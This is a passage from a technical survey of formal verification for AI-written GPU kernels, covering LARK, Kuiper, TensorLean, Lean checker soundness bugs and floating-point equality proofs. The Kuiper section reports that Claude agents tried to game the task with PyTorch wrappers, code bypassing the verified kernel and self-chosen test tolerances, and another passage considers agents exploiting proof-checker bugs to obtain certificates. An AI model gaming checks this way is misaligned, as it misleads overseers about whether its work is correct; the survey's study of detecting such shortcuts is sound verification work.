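| Meaning of each GPU instruction | tests on real GPUs with random operands |
| Threads can run one at a time if there are no races | a known theorem, which the team did not prove in Lean |
| Approximate instructions and a few rounded constants count as exact | a deliberate simplification |
| PyTorch module restated in Lean | tests against the module on random inputs |
| Task's list of arrays, sizes and thread counts | the task's tests launch the kernel with the same list |
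| Definitions of In and Out | human review |
| Formatter that turns data back into text | short enough to read |
| Lean, its axioms and its software | wide use and independent checkers |

For a PTX kernel, the certificate also stops at PTX and does not cover Nvidia's assembler.

Of the items that agents write for each task, only the restatement of the PyTorch module is not covered by a proof. It is separate from the kernel, so one restatement can serve every kernel for that task, and a person needs to review it only once.

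The theorem does not cover rounding or overflow. A separate test compares the kernel's output with PyTorch's on a real GPU, and the report gives the tolerance next to the theorem. The check for rounding and overflow errors therefore still has the problems of any tolerance test.

### ProofWright and the limits of annotations

*ProofWright* (Chatterjee, Zagieboylo and colleagues, 2025), an earlier system built at Nvidia and Georgia Tech, also has language models write material for proofs about CUDA kernels. The models add annotations for VerCors, an existing verification tool that tracks permissions. A thread needs a permission of 1 to write to a memory cell and any positive fraction to read it. VerCors checks that the permissions for a cell never add up to more than 1, so two threads can't write to the same cell at once, and no thread can read it while another writes.

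ProofWright proved the absence of races and illegal memory accesses in up to 74% of the AI-written kernels for KernelBench's single-operator problems. It took about three minutes per kernel. For 14% of the problems, it also proved that the kernel computes the right function. For this step, a program extracts the intended computation from the PyTorch code, and an agent proves theorems about it in Rocq. ProofWright then turns the theorems into annotations that VerCors checks against the kernel.

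The equivalence proofs cover only kernels in which each thread computes one output from the matching inputs. According to Zhang and colleagues, the proofs also require people to prepare each kernel and check model-written annotations by hand. In LARK, a language model does not write the kernel's translation or the theorem's statement.

An annotation that claims too much will fail to verify, but one that restricts the permitted inputs too much can still pass. Chatterjee and colleagues' argument that a wrong annotation will fail to verify covers only the first case. In their example of a race, a sigmoid kernel written by GPT-4.1, several blocks can write the same leftover elements. In the code as printed, this happens only when the array's length is not a multiple of 4 and the blocks have only one or two threads. An annotation that ruled out such small blocks would exclude the race and the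 proof would be valid, but someone would still have to decide whether the restriction is acceptable.

### Kuiper, a language that requires proofs

LARK and ProofWright start from a finished kernel, whereas a Kuiper kernel's source code includes its proof. *Kuiper* (Martínez, Köpcke and colleagues, 2026) builds on F*, a language in which programmers can state exactly what a function requires and guarantees. The verifier checks these statements, and Kuiper then produces ordinary CUDA.

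A simple matrix multiplication in Kuiper gives each thread sole ownership of one output cell and shared read access to the input matrices. Each thread's postcondition is that its cell holds the correct sum of products. The loop invariant is that the running total equals the sum of the products so far. A further proof combines the postconditions of all the threads into one about the whole matrix. The same code and proof work for different number types and memory layouts.

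Martínez and Sorensen used Claude agents to write their 100 Kuiper kernels. For each KernelBench problem, the agents first wrote code that passed the tests, then added the specification and the proof, using the verifier's error messages as feedback. The work became manageable once the agents had built up a library of verified parts. After finishing a kernel for one loss function, they wrote three more in about 60 lines each.

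Early on, the agents also tried to get around the task by writing wrappers that called PyTorch, CUDA code that bypassed the verified kernel, and test scripts with tolerances they chose themselves. The researchers banned these tricks, searched the code for commands that skip a proof, and reviewed every solution by hand. A few proofs about which parts of the GPU can see which data are still missing.

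The resulting kernels are slower than expert CUDA code. Hand-written Kuiper matrix multiplications are competitive with Nvidia's cuBLAS library, so the slowdown isn't a limit of the language.

Kuiper proves memory safety, which LARK's theorem does not cover. But Kuiper doesn't prove that a kernel finishes, so a kernel whose threads wait for each other forever could still pass verification. Its trusted base includes the F* verifier, an SMT solver and the code that generates CUDA, none of which outputs a proof that a small checker could check. It also includes the developers' description of how CUDA behaves, since Nvidia has published no formal definition.

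### Bugs in Lean's proof checker

LARK's guarantee is only as reliable as Lean's proof checker, which Lean's developers call the "kernel" (unrelated to GPU kernels). A soundness bug is a mistake in the checker that lets it accept a false statement, which can then be used to prove anything.

On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you will always reach 1. Lean accepted the disproof, but the proof exploited a bug.

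De Moura (2026) explains the bug in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*. Lean lets users define new data types, including types nested inside others. When the checker processed certain nested definitions, it dropped unused parameters without first checking them, so an invalid expression in such a parameter could go undetected. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after they received a report that isolated the bug.

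The false proof also passed an outdated version of nanoda, an independent checker written in another language. Nanoda did not have the same bug, but this version had an unrelated one that its developers had fixed a week earlier, and Kumar's proof exploited both. The release notes for Lean 4.32.2 say that Comparator, the tool that Lean's developers recommend for proofs from untrusted authors, gave no protection on its own (Lean, 2026).

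More bugs turned up in the same weeks. Patrick Hulin found one with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, and Lean's developers fixed it in version 4.32.1 on July 22 (Lean, 2026). Daniel Selsam of OpenAI found several others with an AI system specialized in cybersecurity, and the developers fixed those too. According to Lean's August release notes, some of the bugs also affected comparator unless users ran another checker alongside it.

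An attacker could trigger the Collatz bug only by sending a definition directly to the proof checker, bypassing the earlier stages of Lean, which would have rejected it. An ordinary mistake in a kernel proof would not do this, but an agent under pressure to produce a certificate might. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) reports never having seen an agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless asked to.

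Paulson (2026) objects in *Why is it all in the kernel?* that storing complete proofs for others to recheck takes a lot of memory. Paulson also knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that the main one missed. Two days later, de Moura reported that nanoda caught all the bugs Selsam had found. This partly answers Paulson, since nanoda would have stopped a false proof that used those bugs. But people found the bugs by searching for them, not because a checker had flagged a real proof.

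### Checkers that come with proofs

Lean's developers responded by adding more checkers and proving some of them correct. In October, De Moura (2026) announced in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that Lean now comes with four checkers besides its own, two of which are new, and that one command runs a proof through all of them.

Con-leche is a proof checker written in Lean and proved consistent, so it can't accept a proof of a contradiction. Claude wrote the checker and the consistency proof under Joachim Breitner's supervision. The consistency proof shows that everything con-leche accepts is true in a mathematical model built from sets. Con-leche can check all of Mathlib, Lean's 2.5-million-line mathematics library, in about 100 seconds with eight threads.

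The proof covers con-leche's source code, but a bug in Lean's compiler could still break the running program. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, which has a different compiler, and proved that the translation refines con-leche's algorithm. Comparing the two programs' results would then miss an error in one compiler only if it coincided with an error in the other.

Some circularity remains, because Lean's original checker checked the proof about con-leche. The proof also assumes that the set theory behind the model is consistent. Some outside assumption is unavoidable, because Gödel showed that no system of this kind can prove its own consistency. This assumption is a familiar one for Lean, whose logic is consistent exactly when standard set theory with infinitely many "inaccessible cardinals" (a type of very large infinite set) is consistent (Bresolin and Mamino,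 2026, *Reflections on Trusting Lean*).

For GPU kernels, proof checking is probably far from the least reliable part of verification. LARK exports each certificate as a separate Lean project, so a skeptic can run all the checkers on it, but none of them would catch a wrong definition of an instruction.

### A correct proof of the wrong statement

No proof checker can verify that a theorem's formal statement means what people intended. Xena's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives an example in two lines of Lean. The code appears to state Fermat's Last Theorem, that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is at least 3, but it uses Lean's natural numbers, which include zero. The statement is therefore false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

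People would notice that mistake quickly, because nobody could prove the statement. A true statement that is too weak is more dangerous. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many with Lean code. According to Xena, in about 38 of 290 cases the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only that Lean had accepted the code could easily assume so.

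The same thing can happen with a GPU kernel. LayerNorm, a normalization step, divides numbers by their standard deviation. PyTorch computes the variance by dividing a sum of squares by n, the count of numbers, while another common convention divides by n − 1. If an agent restates LayerNorm in Lean with n − 1, each output changes by about 0.003% for the 16,384 numbers in LARK's LayerNorm task. Rounding to a 16-bit format with 11 significant bits can change a number by up to 0.05%, so a test against 16-bit outputs would not detect the difference.

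LARK would then reject a correct kernel and certify one that divides by n − 1. All five of Lean's checkers would accept the certificate, because its proof is valid.

If one agent misreads the PyTorch code and another doesn't, the proof fails and someone will probably look for the reason, so a successful proof is some evidence that the specification is right. The evidence is weaker if the same model wrote both the kernel and the specification, since it may have misunderstood the task the same way both times.

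Martínez and Sorensen suggest having agents write several specifications independently, comparing the results, and having people review them. They found that agents rarely wrote weak specifications when the instructions made clear that verification was required. Human review is more practical for specifications than for kernels, because a specification is much shorter and many kernels can share it.

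## Proving kernels equal in 32-bit floating point

Volta's and LARK's theorems are about exact real numbers. *Proving LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Correct and Safe*, by Browne, Lee and Salvi, describes a system that proves equality over 32-bit floating-point numbers. A language model writes a CUDA kernel for a PyTorch program. The system accepts the kernel only if it can prove that, for every permitted input, every output is the same 32-bit number as the PyTorch program's.

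### From two programs to one claim in Lean

Fixed translators convert both programs into Lean without a language model. A tracing tool records the PyTorch program as a graph of operations, and a table maps each operation to its definition in TorchLean, a Lean library of neural-network operations. *TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) does not fix the number type, so one definition of a linear layer works for real numbers, 32-bit floats or intervals. TorchLean can also call CUDA kernels for speed, but their agreement with its definitions is an assumption, which Browne, Lee and Salvi try to prove.

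The other translator accepts a subset of CUDA. It turns the kernel into a sequential program in Velvet, a Lean library for proofs about programs with loops and assignments. In this program, the threads run one at a time, and barriers separate the phases. The translation is valid only if the kernel has no data races, which the translator assumes. The proof must show that when the program ends, each output cell holds the value that the TorchLean definition gives.

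Velvet breaks the claim into smaller conditions and sends them to cvc5, an SMT solver. If cvc5 fails, a second agent has 300 seconds to complete the proof in Lean or explain why the kernel is wrong. VerCors, which ProofWright also uses, separately checks the CUDA code for races and illegal memory accesses.

### A zero with the wrong sign

One KernelBench problem multiplies matrices, adds a bias and applies ReLU. Claude Opus 5 wrote the ReLU as "0 if y < 0, otherwise y" in its first three attempts. This is correct over the real numbers, but in floating point negative zero is not less than zero, so the kernel returns −0 where the reference returns +0, and the proof failed.

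No tolerance test could find this, because the difference between −0 and +0 is zero. It would be harmless in most models, since it matters only if a later step divides by the result or reads its sign.

Another attempt used "0 if y ≤ 0, otherwise y", which agrees with the reference on every input. The system rejected that too, because the solver could not prove it equal to the reference's maximum function, so a rejected kernel may still be correct.

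### An exponential without a definition

The sigmoid kernel computes 1 / (1 + eˣ) with −x in place of x. The IEEE 754 standard recommends correct rounding for exponentials but doesn't require it, because nobody knows in advance how much extra precision a given input will need. Libraries can therefore return different last digits. Browne, Lee and Salvi leave the exponential uninterpreted: both programs call a function E about which Lean knows nothing. The kernel and the reference both become

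1 / (1 + E(−x)),

and since they do the same addition and division, they are equal whatever E is.

For the theorem to apply to running code, PyTorch and the kernel must compute the same E for every 32-bit input. They do if both call the same library routine on the same GPU, but they may not if PyTorch runs on a CPU. The routine need not be accurate. If it returned 7 for every input, the two programs would still produce the same incorrect results.

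For ELU, another activation function, the GPT model used Nvidia's faster, approximate exponential. The translator treats this and the ordinary exponential as two different unknown functions, so the proof failed and the model went back to the ordinary one.

Leaving E undefined also rules out algebra such as

eˣ / (1 + eˣ) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

This equation is false in 32-bit arithmetic. At x = 100, the left side is infinity divided by infinity, which is NaN, and the right side is 1. The equation depends on the rule for multiplying exponentials. Volta also needs that rule for the one-pass softmax in FlashAttention, so a proof of that kernel would fail in 32-bit arithmetic.

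The system rejected GPT's softmax kernel in all five attempts, but this was probably a false alarm about the kernel as a whole. The kernel found the largest score with CUDA's *fmaxf*, which drops NaNs, while the reference's maximum passes them on. The two maximums do differ, and Browne, Lee and Salvi call this a real discrepancy. But softmax also adds up the exponentials of all the scores, so a single NaN should make the total NaN, and then every output, whichever maximum the kernel subtracted. The proof can't use this argument because it has no rule that E(NaN) is NaN.

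### Results on 30 problems

The researchers chose 30 KernelBench problems that their translators could handle. Each model had five attempts per problem, not counting kernels that the translator couldn't read. A problem counts under "both" only if the same attempt passed both checks.

| Type of problem | Problems | Opus 5: equal | Opus 5: safe | Opus 5: both | GPT-5.6 Terra: equal | GPT-5.6 Terra: safe | GPT-5.6 Terra: both |
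|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each number separately | 11 | 11 | 11 | 11 | 6 | 11 | 6 |
| Matrix multiplication | 8 | 8 | 5 | 5 | 8 | 6 | 4 |
| Matrix multiplication with further steps | 7 | 7 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Softmax and norms | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 30 | 30 | 23 | 22 | 18 | 23 | 11 |

Opus 5 did much better on equality, while each model passed the safety check on 23 problems. The counts by type show these can't have been the same 23, although the paper says they were. Some safety failures came from missing annotations. One of Opus 5's matrix multiplications never read outside its arrays, but VerCors could confirm this only after the model had stated the arrays' sizes and repeated them as loop invariants.

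These figures come from one run per model. They don't measure speed, since the pipeline needs no GPU and the researchers did not aim for fast kernels. A kernel optimized for speed would probably be harder to prove correct, even if its output were bit-for-bit identical.

### What the equality proof takes on trust

The researchers trust the answers of the solver cvc5, although existing software can turn some solver results into proofs that Lean can check. They write in the abstract that Lean's proof checker always checks the floating-point proofs, which is hard to reconcile with trusting cvc5.

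They also assume the CUDA translator is correct. LARK checks its translator with a formatter, while Browne, Lee and Salvi rely on theirs being small enough for people to inspect.

The equality proof assumes that the kernels are race-free, and VerCors has to prove that they are. For seven problems, none of Opus 5's kernels passed VerCors, so the equality theorems for those problems depend on an unproved assumption. VerCors's result also depends on the agent's annotations, which can restrict the inputs. The instructions tell the agent to keep these restrictions as weak as is reasonable, but nothing enforces this.

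The theorem covers CUDA source code, but compilation can still change the bits of the result. By default, Nvidia's compiler turns a separate multiplication and addition into a fused multiply-add. In *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core*, Yang, Deng and colleagues (2026) warn that the assembler may also regroup the terms of a sum.

### Why a split sum is not equal

Each entry of a matrix product is a sum of products, and the specification adds them in a fixed order, one at a time. Suppose there are four products: 100,000,000, 1, −100,000,000 and 1. In 32-bit arithmetic, adding them in order gives

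((100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000) + 1 = 1.

A kernel that splits the sum between two threads gets

(100,000,000 + 1) + (−100,000,000 + 1) = 0.

The exact answer is 2, so neither order gives the right result. But the two results also differ from each other, so the kernels are not equal in 32-bit floating point, and even a better prover couldn't prove that they are.

The fixed order rules out many of the changes that make matrix multiplication fast. A kernel can't split a long sum among blocks or add subtotals in pairs. It also can't use tensor cores in the usual way, because according to Yang and colleagues one tensor-core instruction adds a whole group of products to the running total and rounds once. Even PyTorch may not match the specification, because on Nvidia chips it normally uses cuBLAS for matrix multiplication, and cuBLAS's order of addition depends on the matrices' dimensions. The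 output of a kernel that the system has proved equal to the specification can therefore differ in its last bits from the output of the PyTorch module it should replace.

Some optimizations leave the output bits unchanged. Yang and colleagues built a checker that reads two compiled kernels and compares the order of their additions. They tried 6,304 configurations of one 16-bit matrix multiplication, and all gave the same bits. Changing the size of the output tiles, or how early the kernel loads its data, doesn't change the order in which each entry is summed. For FlashAttention, 2,720 configurations gave 266 different sets of output bits, so a search limited to one of those sets would have about ten configurations to choose from on average.

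### Specifying a faster order

One solution is to put a faster order of addition in the specification. Yang and colleagues worked out the orders that cuBLAS uses, which Nvidia doesn't fully document. They filled a row with zeros except for 1,024, −1,024 and a number small enough to be lost to rounding when added to 1,024. If the small number remained in the result, the large ones had cancelled before it was added. By moving these numbers along the row, they could see where cuBLAS split it. It split one row of 576 products into three parts of 192.

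Kernels written to follow these orders matched cuBLAS bit for bit on 110,753 of 110,813 random shapes. The other 60 exposed a bug in cuBLAS, which left out the last few products of some very long sums. On large multiplications from real models, the matching kernels ran at 56% to 93% of cuBLAS's speed, compared with 61% to 88% for Triton kernels that didn't have to follow cuBLAS's order. But cuBLAS's order depends on the chip and the library version, so a specification that copied it would need updating whenever either changed.

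A balanced tree adds numbers in pairs, then adds the subtotals in pairs, in an order that doesn't depend on the chip. Yang and colleagues made Triton's compiler use one, and 19 of 27 tuned kernels came within 10% of the speed they reached when the order was unrestricted. C++'s existing parallel sum leaves the grouping open. *Canonical Parallel Reduction*, a draft proposal for the language, would standardize one tree that suits parallel hardware.

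*CertiSum* (2026) describes keeping every digit while adding and rounding once at the end. Any order of addition then gives the same bits, so a proof that two kernels add the same terms would also prove their sums bitwise equal. However, the running total needs 2,098 bits for sums of 64-bit numbers, and Yang and colleagues put the extra work at several times the usual amount.

### Permitting a set of orders

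The specification could instead accept the result of any order, much as LLVM's "reassoc" flag permits any grouping. The kernel would then need to refine the reference rather than equal it, and a proof would only need to identify the order the kernel uses.

TorchLean already has a suitable definition of a valid sum, in *NN.Floats.IEEEExec.Reductions*. A number r is a valid sum of a list if some tree of 32-bit additions uses each number in the list exactly once, in any order, and gives r. For the four products above, the valid sums are 0, 1 and 2. The matrix specifications of Browne, Lee and Salvi don't use this definition.

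A proof would have to show that the kernel adds each term exactly once. SentryWard already does this over the real numbers. In an example from Wu and colleagues, the reference adds products numbered by k, while the kernel adds them in groups of 64, with k = 64i + k′ and k′ running from 0 to 63. The tool checks that this formula produces every k exactly once. A floating-point version would also have to check the precision of every subtotal, since a kernel that stored its subtotals in 16 bits could give a result that no order of 32-bit additions could produce.

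The definition would need to cover more of what GPUs do, including fused multiply-adds and tensor cores. TorchLean's trees describe neither, because they round each product and then add two numbers at a time.

Overflow also depends on the order of addition. Adding 3 × 10³⁸, 3 × 10³⁸ and −3 × 10³⁸ from left to right gives infinity, but starting with the last two gives 3 × 10³⁸. TorchLean's definition includes only sums that stay finite throughout, so a proof would need limits on the inputs, and the specification would need a separate rule for infinities and NaNs.

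If a sum has several valid results, a later comparison may be true for some of them and false for others. If a program computes the same sum x twice, in different orders, x − x may not be zero. Becker and colleagues dealt with such problems in Icing, where programmers mark the expressions that a compiler may rearrange. The value of a marked expression is a tree of operations, which the compiler may still rewrite. The tree becomes a number only when the program needs one, for instance to choose a branch. Icing restricts rewrites that copy an expression, because the compiler could rearrange each copy differently.

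*RESOLVE* (2026) combines bit-level proof with real arithmetic. It reduces the kernels to simpler versions and proves that each simpler version matches, bit for bit, a kernel written in Kuiper, the language that requires proofs. It then shows that the Kuiper kernels approximate the same real-number formula. This method allows kernels to group their sums differently, but it doesn't bound the error.

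Allowing additions in any order guarantees neither accuracy nor repeatable results from a kernel with atomic additions. Some widely used interfaces guarantee very little about sums. According to the documentation for JAX, Google's numerical library, the operation passed to its general "reduce" function must be associative, or the result is undefined. Floating-point addition isn't associative, so the documentation, read literally, guarantees nothing about an ordinary sum. An older specification of StableHLO, a common format for machine-learning programs, lets each implementation choose the order of some updates and doesn't guarantee numerical accuracy.

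TorchLean does prove an error bound for its valid sums. For n numbers, every valid sum is within

((1 + u)ⁿ⁻¹ − 1) × (|x₁| + |x₂| + … + |xₙ|)

of the exact one, where u is 2⁻²⁴ for 32-bit rounding. This is about the same as the bound for adding from left to right, so it is loose for a kernel that adds in pairs. For the four products, the general bound is about 36, so a specification that consisted only of the bound would accept any answer from about −34 to 38. The set of orders permits only 0, 1 and 2.

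## TensorLean, proofs of production kernels with rounding bounds

TensorLean, a verifier from Columbia University and the security company CertiK, proves that kernels already in use compute the right formula over the real numbers. That proof doesn't limit rounding error, so TensorLean also proves a bound on it. Sutter (2026) reports in *A Team of Researchers from Columbia and CertiK Introduce TensorLean* that the researchers ran it on 149 kernel instances, which are kernels compiled with particular settings. They proved 83 correct, and the other 66 led them to 38 bugs. The 149 include every kernel in FlashAttention-2, -3 and -4 and in DeepGEMM, a library for matrix multiplication.

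TensorLean takes a kernel's unmodified source code, compiles it to PTX and tries to prove that:

- the kernel has no data races
- it finishes
- its output is within a tolerance of the right answer
- it leaves all other memory unchanged.

LARK's theorem does not exclude stray writes, and Kuiper's does not exclude a kernel that runs forever.

### What the developer writes

A developer describes each kernel's task in a Lean specification with five parts. The table shows an invented example for the matrix multiplication C = AB.

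| Part | What it states | Example |
|---|---|---|
| spec_math | the formula | A @ B |
| spec_mut | the memory that the kernel may change | C |
| spec_layout | how the arrays lie in memory | A by rows, B by columns |
| spec_tol | the tolerance | 0.1 |
| requires | what must be true of the input | all entries between −1 and 1 |

The operators have the same names as in PyTorch, which makes it easier to compare a formula with the module it describes. The formula is separate from the layout, so two kernels that store their matrices differently can share the same formula.

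The specifications total 10,278 lines, about one-fifteenth of the 151,285 lines of kernel source. People therefore have much less to review, but the specifications include the tolerance and input conditions, which the developer chooses.

### One graph for every thread order

TensorLean builds a happens-before graph to rule out races. Each node is an event, such as a read, a write or an arrival at a barrier. A path from one event to another means the first happens before the second however the GPU schedules the threads. The kernel has a race if no path connects two conflicting accesses to the same memory cell.

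Suppose thread i writes to cell i, waits at a barrier, and then reads cell i + 1. The barrier puts every write before every read, so there is no race. If the threads then write to their cells again without another barrier, thread i + 1 may overwrite cell i + 1 before thread i has read it. This argument works for any i, so the checker can treat i as a symbol instead of checking each thread separately. TensorLean does this for threads, blocks and loop iterations, whereas Volta examines only the first block.

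The graph also helps to show that the kernel finishes. If one thread waits for a signal that another will send only after receiving one from the first, both will wait forever.

Once TensorLean has excluded races, it runs the kernel on symbols, as Volta does, to find out what the final memory contains.

### Replacing a loop with a formula

Fast kernels process long rows of numbers in tiles, and symbolically executing every iteration of the loop over those tiles produces enormous formulas. TensorLean replaces the loop with a closed form, which gives the result after any number of iterations. According to Sutter, this takes only one SMT query per loop.

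The one-pass softmax in FlashAttention, with its running maximum m and rescaled total d, shows how this can work. After any number of scores, the closed form is

d × e^m = the sum of eˣ over all scores x read so far.

Another score x changes the maximum to m′ and the total to d × e^(m − m′) + e^(x − m′). Multiplying that total by e^m′ gives

d × e^m + eˣ.

The right-hand side of the closed form has also grown by eˣ, so the formula still holds, and this one step covers a row of any length.

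TensorLean states its loop invariants over semirings. A semiring is a set with two operations that follow most of the usual laws of addition and multiplication, although subtraction may be impossible. Ordinary sums of products fit this description. So do running maxima, with "take the larger" in place of addition and ordinary addition in place of multiplication. The distributive law then becomes

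max(a, b) + c = max(a + c, b + c).

One general method can therefore handle loops whose code looks quite different. Where necessary, a developer can guide the prover by adding an assertion to the kernel's source. TensorLean proves each assertion once and can then reuse it.

### The tolerance proof

Let S be the value of the specification's formula for some input, K the value the kernel would compute with exact real numbers, and K̂ the value it computes with rounding. Then

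|K̂ − S| ≤ |K̂ − K| + |K − S|.

TensorLean proves that the last term, the algebraic error, is zero, and it separately bounds the rounding error, |K̂ − K|. The kernel passes if the bound is no larger than the tolerance.

In an ordinary test, the tolerance has to cover both algebraic and rounding error. TensorLean requires the algebraic error to be zero, so at any tolerance it would reject the all-zeros softmax kernel that KernelBench accepts. This requirement is awkward for a kernel that deliberately replaces an exponential with a polynomial, because the approximation error would need its own bound.

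The standard model of rounding error, which may differ in detail from TensorLean's, gives an idea of how the rounding part works. Each operation returns the exact result multiplied by 1 + δ, where δ can be any number between −u and u. For 32-bit numbers rounded to the nearest value, u is 2⁻²⁴. A kernel that computes ab + cd with two multiplications and an addition then returns

(ab(1 + δ₁) + cd(1 + δ₂))(1 + δ₃).

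Multiplying this out shows that the error is at most

(2u + u²) × (|ab| + |cd|).

If all four inputs are between −1 and 1, that is about 2.4 × 10⁻⁷.

For the matrix multiplication in the table, suppose the inputs are FP16 numbers, the output is in 32 bits, and each entry is a sum of 4,096 products. A product of two FP16 numbers fits exactly in 32 bits, so only the additions round. If the kernel adds the products from left to right, a product can pass through 4,095 additions, and the bound is

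4,095 × 2⁻²⁴ × 4,096 ≈ 1.

The proof fails at a tolerance of 0.1. If the kernel instead adds the products in groups of 64 and then adds the 64 subtotals, each product passes through at most 126 additions. The bound falls to about 0.03, so the proof succeeds.

Both bounds are much larger than the typical error, as most worst-case bounds are. For inputs spread evenly between −1 and 1, the left-to-right sum would typically be wrong by about 0.00002, or about 1/50,000 of its bound. If a kernel can't be proved to meet its tolerance, a developer can narrow the permitted inputs, regroup the sum or accept a larger tolerance.

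Even a loose bound can catch faults that Volta and LARK ignore. If the grouped kernel kept its running totals in FP16, u would be 2⁻¹¹ and the bound would be about 250, far above the tolerance.

The model does not hold when a result overflows, and it needs an extra term for numbers very close to zero. In the example, the limit on the inputs keeps every total near or below 4,096, so overflow is impossible. Without such a limit, the proof would have to rule out overflow another way.

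*TorchLean: Formalizing Neural Networks in Lean* describes FloatLib, a Lean library that offers another way to prove rounding bounds and lets users choose the numerical precision.

### The 38 bugs

FlashAttention accounts for 102 of the 149 instances. TensorLean proved all four properties for 56 of them, and each of the other 46 failed because of a bug in the source. Many of the failed instances must share bugs, since the researchers found only 23 in FlashAttention. They also found seven in Liger Kernel, three in TileOPs, two each in TileLang and DeepGEMM, and one in Triton. The table counts a bug more than once if it belongs to several types.

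| Type of bug | Number |
|---|---|
| Memory access error | 19 |
| Numerical bug | 13 |
| Data race | 7 |
| Read of uninitialized memory | 5 |
| Undefined behavior | 5 |
| Error in the algorithm | 3 |
| Miscompilation | 2 |
| Deadlock | 1 |

A checker that read only the source code would have missed the miscompilations, in which a compiler translated correct code wrongly.

One of the races, in FlashAttention-4, never appeared in 17,760 test runs. That many clean runs is weaker evidence than it sounds. If a race spoils one call in 10,000 at random, the chance of seeing nothing in 17,760 calls is

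(1 − 1/10,000)^17,760 ≈ 17%.

A model with 50 attention layers that trains for 100,000 steps calls the kernel five million times on each GPU, so it would get about 500 wrong results. Repeated tests on one machine are also less informative than independent ones, because the timing may hardly vary.

The TensorLean team has reported all 38 bugs to the projects. Until maintainers confirm them, the count depends partly on the team's own specifications. For example, if a kernel fails on an array size its developers never meant to support, that counts as a bug only if the specification permits that size. An unproved kernel is still more informative here than an unproved result in Alive2's tests on real programs, where many checks timed out.

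TensorLean passes its proof goals to Lean's proof checker and two SMT solvers, Z3 and cvc5. The extra checkers that de Moura announced for Lean can catch a solver's error only if the solver outputs a proof. TensorLean's trusted base also includes a 1,800-line PTX parser and the description of what each PTX instruction does.

### Barriers that count bytes

The happens-before graph is harder to build for asynchronous kernels, because special units copy data and multiply matrices while the threads that requested the work keep running. SentryWard, the checker for such kernels, also builds one, and Wu and colleagues illustrate it with a matrix multiplication.

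A warp is a group of 32 threads. In the example, one warp requests tiles of the input matrices, and another tells the tensor cores to multiply them. The kernel has to enforce three orders:

- each tile must arrive before the multiplication reads it
- the multiplication must finish reading before the next tile overwrites the memory
- every multiplication must finish before the threads copy out the result.

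If the last wait is missing, the kernel gives the right answer whenever the tensor cores happen to finish in time. SentryWard found a closely related missing wait in CUTLASS.

The barriers in these kernels count bytes of data as well as threads. A barrier can open too early if one copy arrives before the thread has announced the next one. Each opening starts a new phase and resets the counts, so later arrivals would count toward the wrong phase.

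SentryWard follows the kernel through one possible schedule and records the phase of each update and wait. It then searches the graph to check that no other schedule could put any of them in a different phase, without going through the schedules one at a time. If the check succeeds, the same graph describes every run.

When the team used SentryWard to remove unneeded barriers from 95 kernels, it eliminated 37.7% of the synchronization points that the kernels executed.

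### Proofs about what a read may return

SentryWard requires that input data not affect which instructions a thread executes. Luk, Tom and Ben Koska of SF Tensor removed this restriction in *Formalizing PTX in Lean to Prove GPU Kernel Correctness* (2026) by modeling PTX's memory rules in Lean. They built on work by Lustig and colleagues, who formalized the rules for which values a read may return.

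In the new model, each thread runs by itself, and an "oracle" supplies every value from outside the thread, such as the result of a memory read. The oracle can return any value, but the model discards every run whose values break the memory rules. A theorem about the kernel must hold for all remaining runs.

Suppose cell x starts at 0, thread 0 writes 1 to it, both threads wait at a barrier, and thread 1 reads x. The oracle could return 0 or 1, but the barrier puts the write before the read, so the rules exclude 0. The theorem "thread 1 reads 1" therefore holds, though it would be false without the barrier.

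The model also covers some less familiar rules, such as those for proxies, Nvidia's term for the different routes that ordinary instructions and asynchronous copies take to memory. An ordinary barrier may not order two accesses that use different proxies, so the kernel may need a special fence between them.

One of the verified kernels uses a shared counter to hand out jobs. Each of two blocks atomically adds 1 to the counter, receives the old value and does the job with that number. Which block does which job depends on timing, so the threads don't follow a fixed list of instructions, which Volta requires. But the two blocks never receive the same number, because the additions are atomic. Another proof covers a sequence of three kernels that send each token to one of two experts and combine the results.

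Koska and colleagues also prove that every permitted launch has at least one finished run. Otherwise, a theorem about every finished run could be true only because the model permitted none. Where Nvidia's documentation is ambiguous, their model permits more behavior, so a misreading is more likely to prevent the proof of a true claim than to allow the proof of a false one.

| | SentryWard | Koska and colleagues |
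|---|---|---|
| Asynchronous copies and tensor cores | yes | yes |
| Control flow that depends on the data | no | yes |
| Array sizes | fixed | any that meet stated conditions |
| When other threads see a write | immediately | as the PTX memory rules allow |
| Numbers | exact reals | exact reals |
| Proof | automatic | written in Lean with help from language models |
| Code | 189 configurations from 12 libraries and compilers | 9 hand-written kernels |

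This generality requires long proofs. The nine kernels have 454 instructions in total, and their proofs run to 34,034 lines, or about 75 lines per instruction. Half of those lines are for a single matrix multiplication that uses asynchronous copies and tensor cores. The model has only 2,629 lines of definitions. The researchers wrote the PTX by hand because compilers rearrange code in ways that make proofs harder, so the results don't yet show that the method works on production kernels. There is much stronger evidence that SentryWard and TensorLean do. Of the three projects, only TensorLean bounds the rounding error.

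### Below PTX

A proof about PTX holds for the running program only if ptxas, Nvidia's closed-source assembler, translates the kernel correctly. Koska and colleagues state that they assume this, and that they also assume the hardware is correct and the kernel has no undefined behavior.

Trusting ptxas to translate correctly is a substantial assumption, given how many mistakes arm-tv found in LLVM's ARM backend, which does a similar job. A tool like arm-tv for Nvidia's chips would need a description of their machine code, but Nvidia keeps most of its software closed. *Reverse Engineering the CUDA Software Stack* (Stapleton, 2026) presents a "clean-room" toolchain, built independently of Nvidia's code, for the machine code of one chip, the GB10. This is a useful start on checking the assembler, but it does not prove that ptxas translates any particular kernel correctly.

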